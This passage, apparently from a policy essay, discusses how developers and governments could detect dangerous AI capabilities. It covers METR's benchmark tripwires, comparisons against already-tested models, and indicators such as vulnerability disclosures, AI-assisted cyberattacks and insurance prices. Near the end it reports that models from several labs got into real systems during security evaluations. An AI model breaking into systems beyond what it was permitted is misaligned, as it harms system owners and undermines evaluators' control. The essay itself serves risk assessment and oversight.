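METR's template uses general scores for a much more limited purpose. It is for developers whose models are well behind the frontier and who can't justify expensive tests of every danger. The developer picks cheap benchmarks, some general and some closer to weapons, hacking or AI research, and sets a maximum score on each. As long as a model stays below all of these limits, the developer treats it as not posing catastrophic risks. If the model exceeds any of them, the developer tests it more fully and uses the results to decide which security measures and safeguards it needs.

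METR concedes that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", but a rough proxy can still work as a tripwire because a late alarm is much worse than an early one. If the tripwire goes off too early, the developer runs tests it didn't need. If it goes off too late, a dangerous model may already be in use. The developer can therefore set the limits low and accept some false alarms. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, a model that has just reached a tripwire 6.5 points below the danger level has only a 5% chance of being dangerous already, but the developer starts the expensive tests about half a year early on average.

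That calculation again requires a known danger level, which METR avoids needing by comparing models with one another. In its template, METR suggests limits below the scores of the best models of early 2024 and, for the hazard-related tests, well below those of human experts. A developer then needs to know only that its model is weaker than others that people have already tested and used. The template excludes models specially trained on chemical or biological data, which could be dangerous without scoring highly on general tests. METR also asks developers to forecast how much training compute would take their models over the limits, so that they can prepare.

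Leading companies use similar comparisons. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low with its existing precautions, and that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested the model directly, including on cyber skills. It assumed that Claude Opus 5 could help make known types of chemical and biological weapons, even though it judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

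This reasoning is sound for a model that is less capable than a well-tested one. The most capable model has no stronger model to be compared with, so a tripwire can only trigger the direct tests. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy shows how much a single step beyond the last tested model can change.

### Vulnerabilities, attacks and insurance prices

Lewis doubts that any general scale measures ability in equal steps, and would rather argue from concrete indicators such as security incidents, software vulnerabilities and insurance prices. A government can act on a rise in computer break-ins without first deciding what a point on a capability index means.

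The number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed rose quickly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), disclosures by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline that month and 262% above it in May. The June total of about 1,500 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the announcement.

These counts also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which had been heavily audited and whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch concluded that the model was clearly much better at exploiting known weaknesses, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding new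 ones.

Attacks took longer to increase. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On November 3 experts still hadn't observed one, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed much of the rise to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness.

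The public confirmation came more than seven months after AISI's results for Mythos Preview, and about two months after the attacks began to increase. A government that had waited for it would have used up nearly a quarter of a 32-month lead time, and some of the victims would already have been harmed. However, the attack figures reflect the strength of the defence, which a test of the model alone does not.

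Insurance premiums could in principle change sooner, since insurers charge for the losses they expect. But premiums also depend on competition and past claims, and insurers have little reason to charge for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to pay or collect on a claim.

Near misses are more useful as warnings because they can alert people before serious damage occurs. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. The surge in vulnerability reports can serve as a similar warning. With biological weapons, however, the first clear incident could be a catastrophe.
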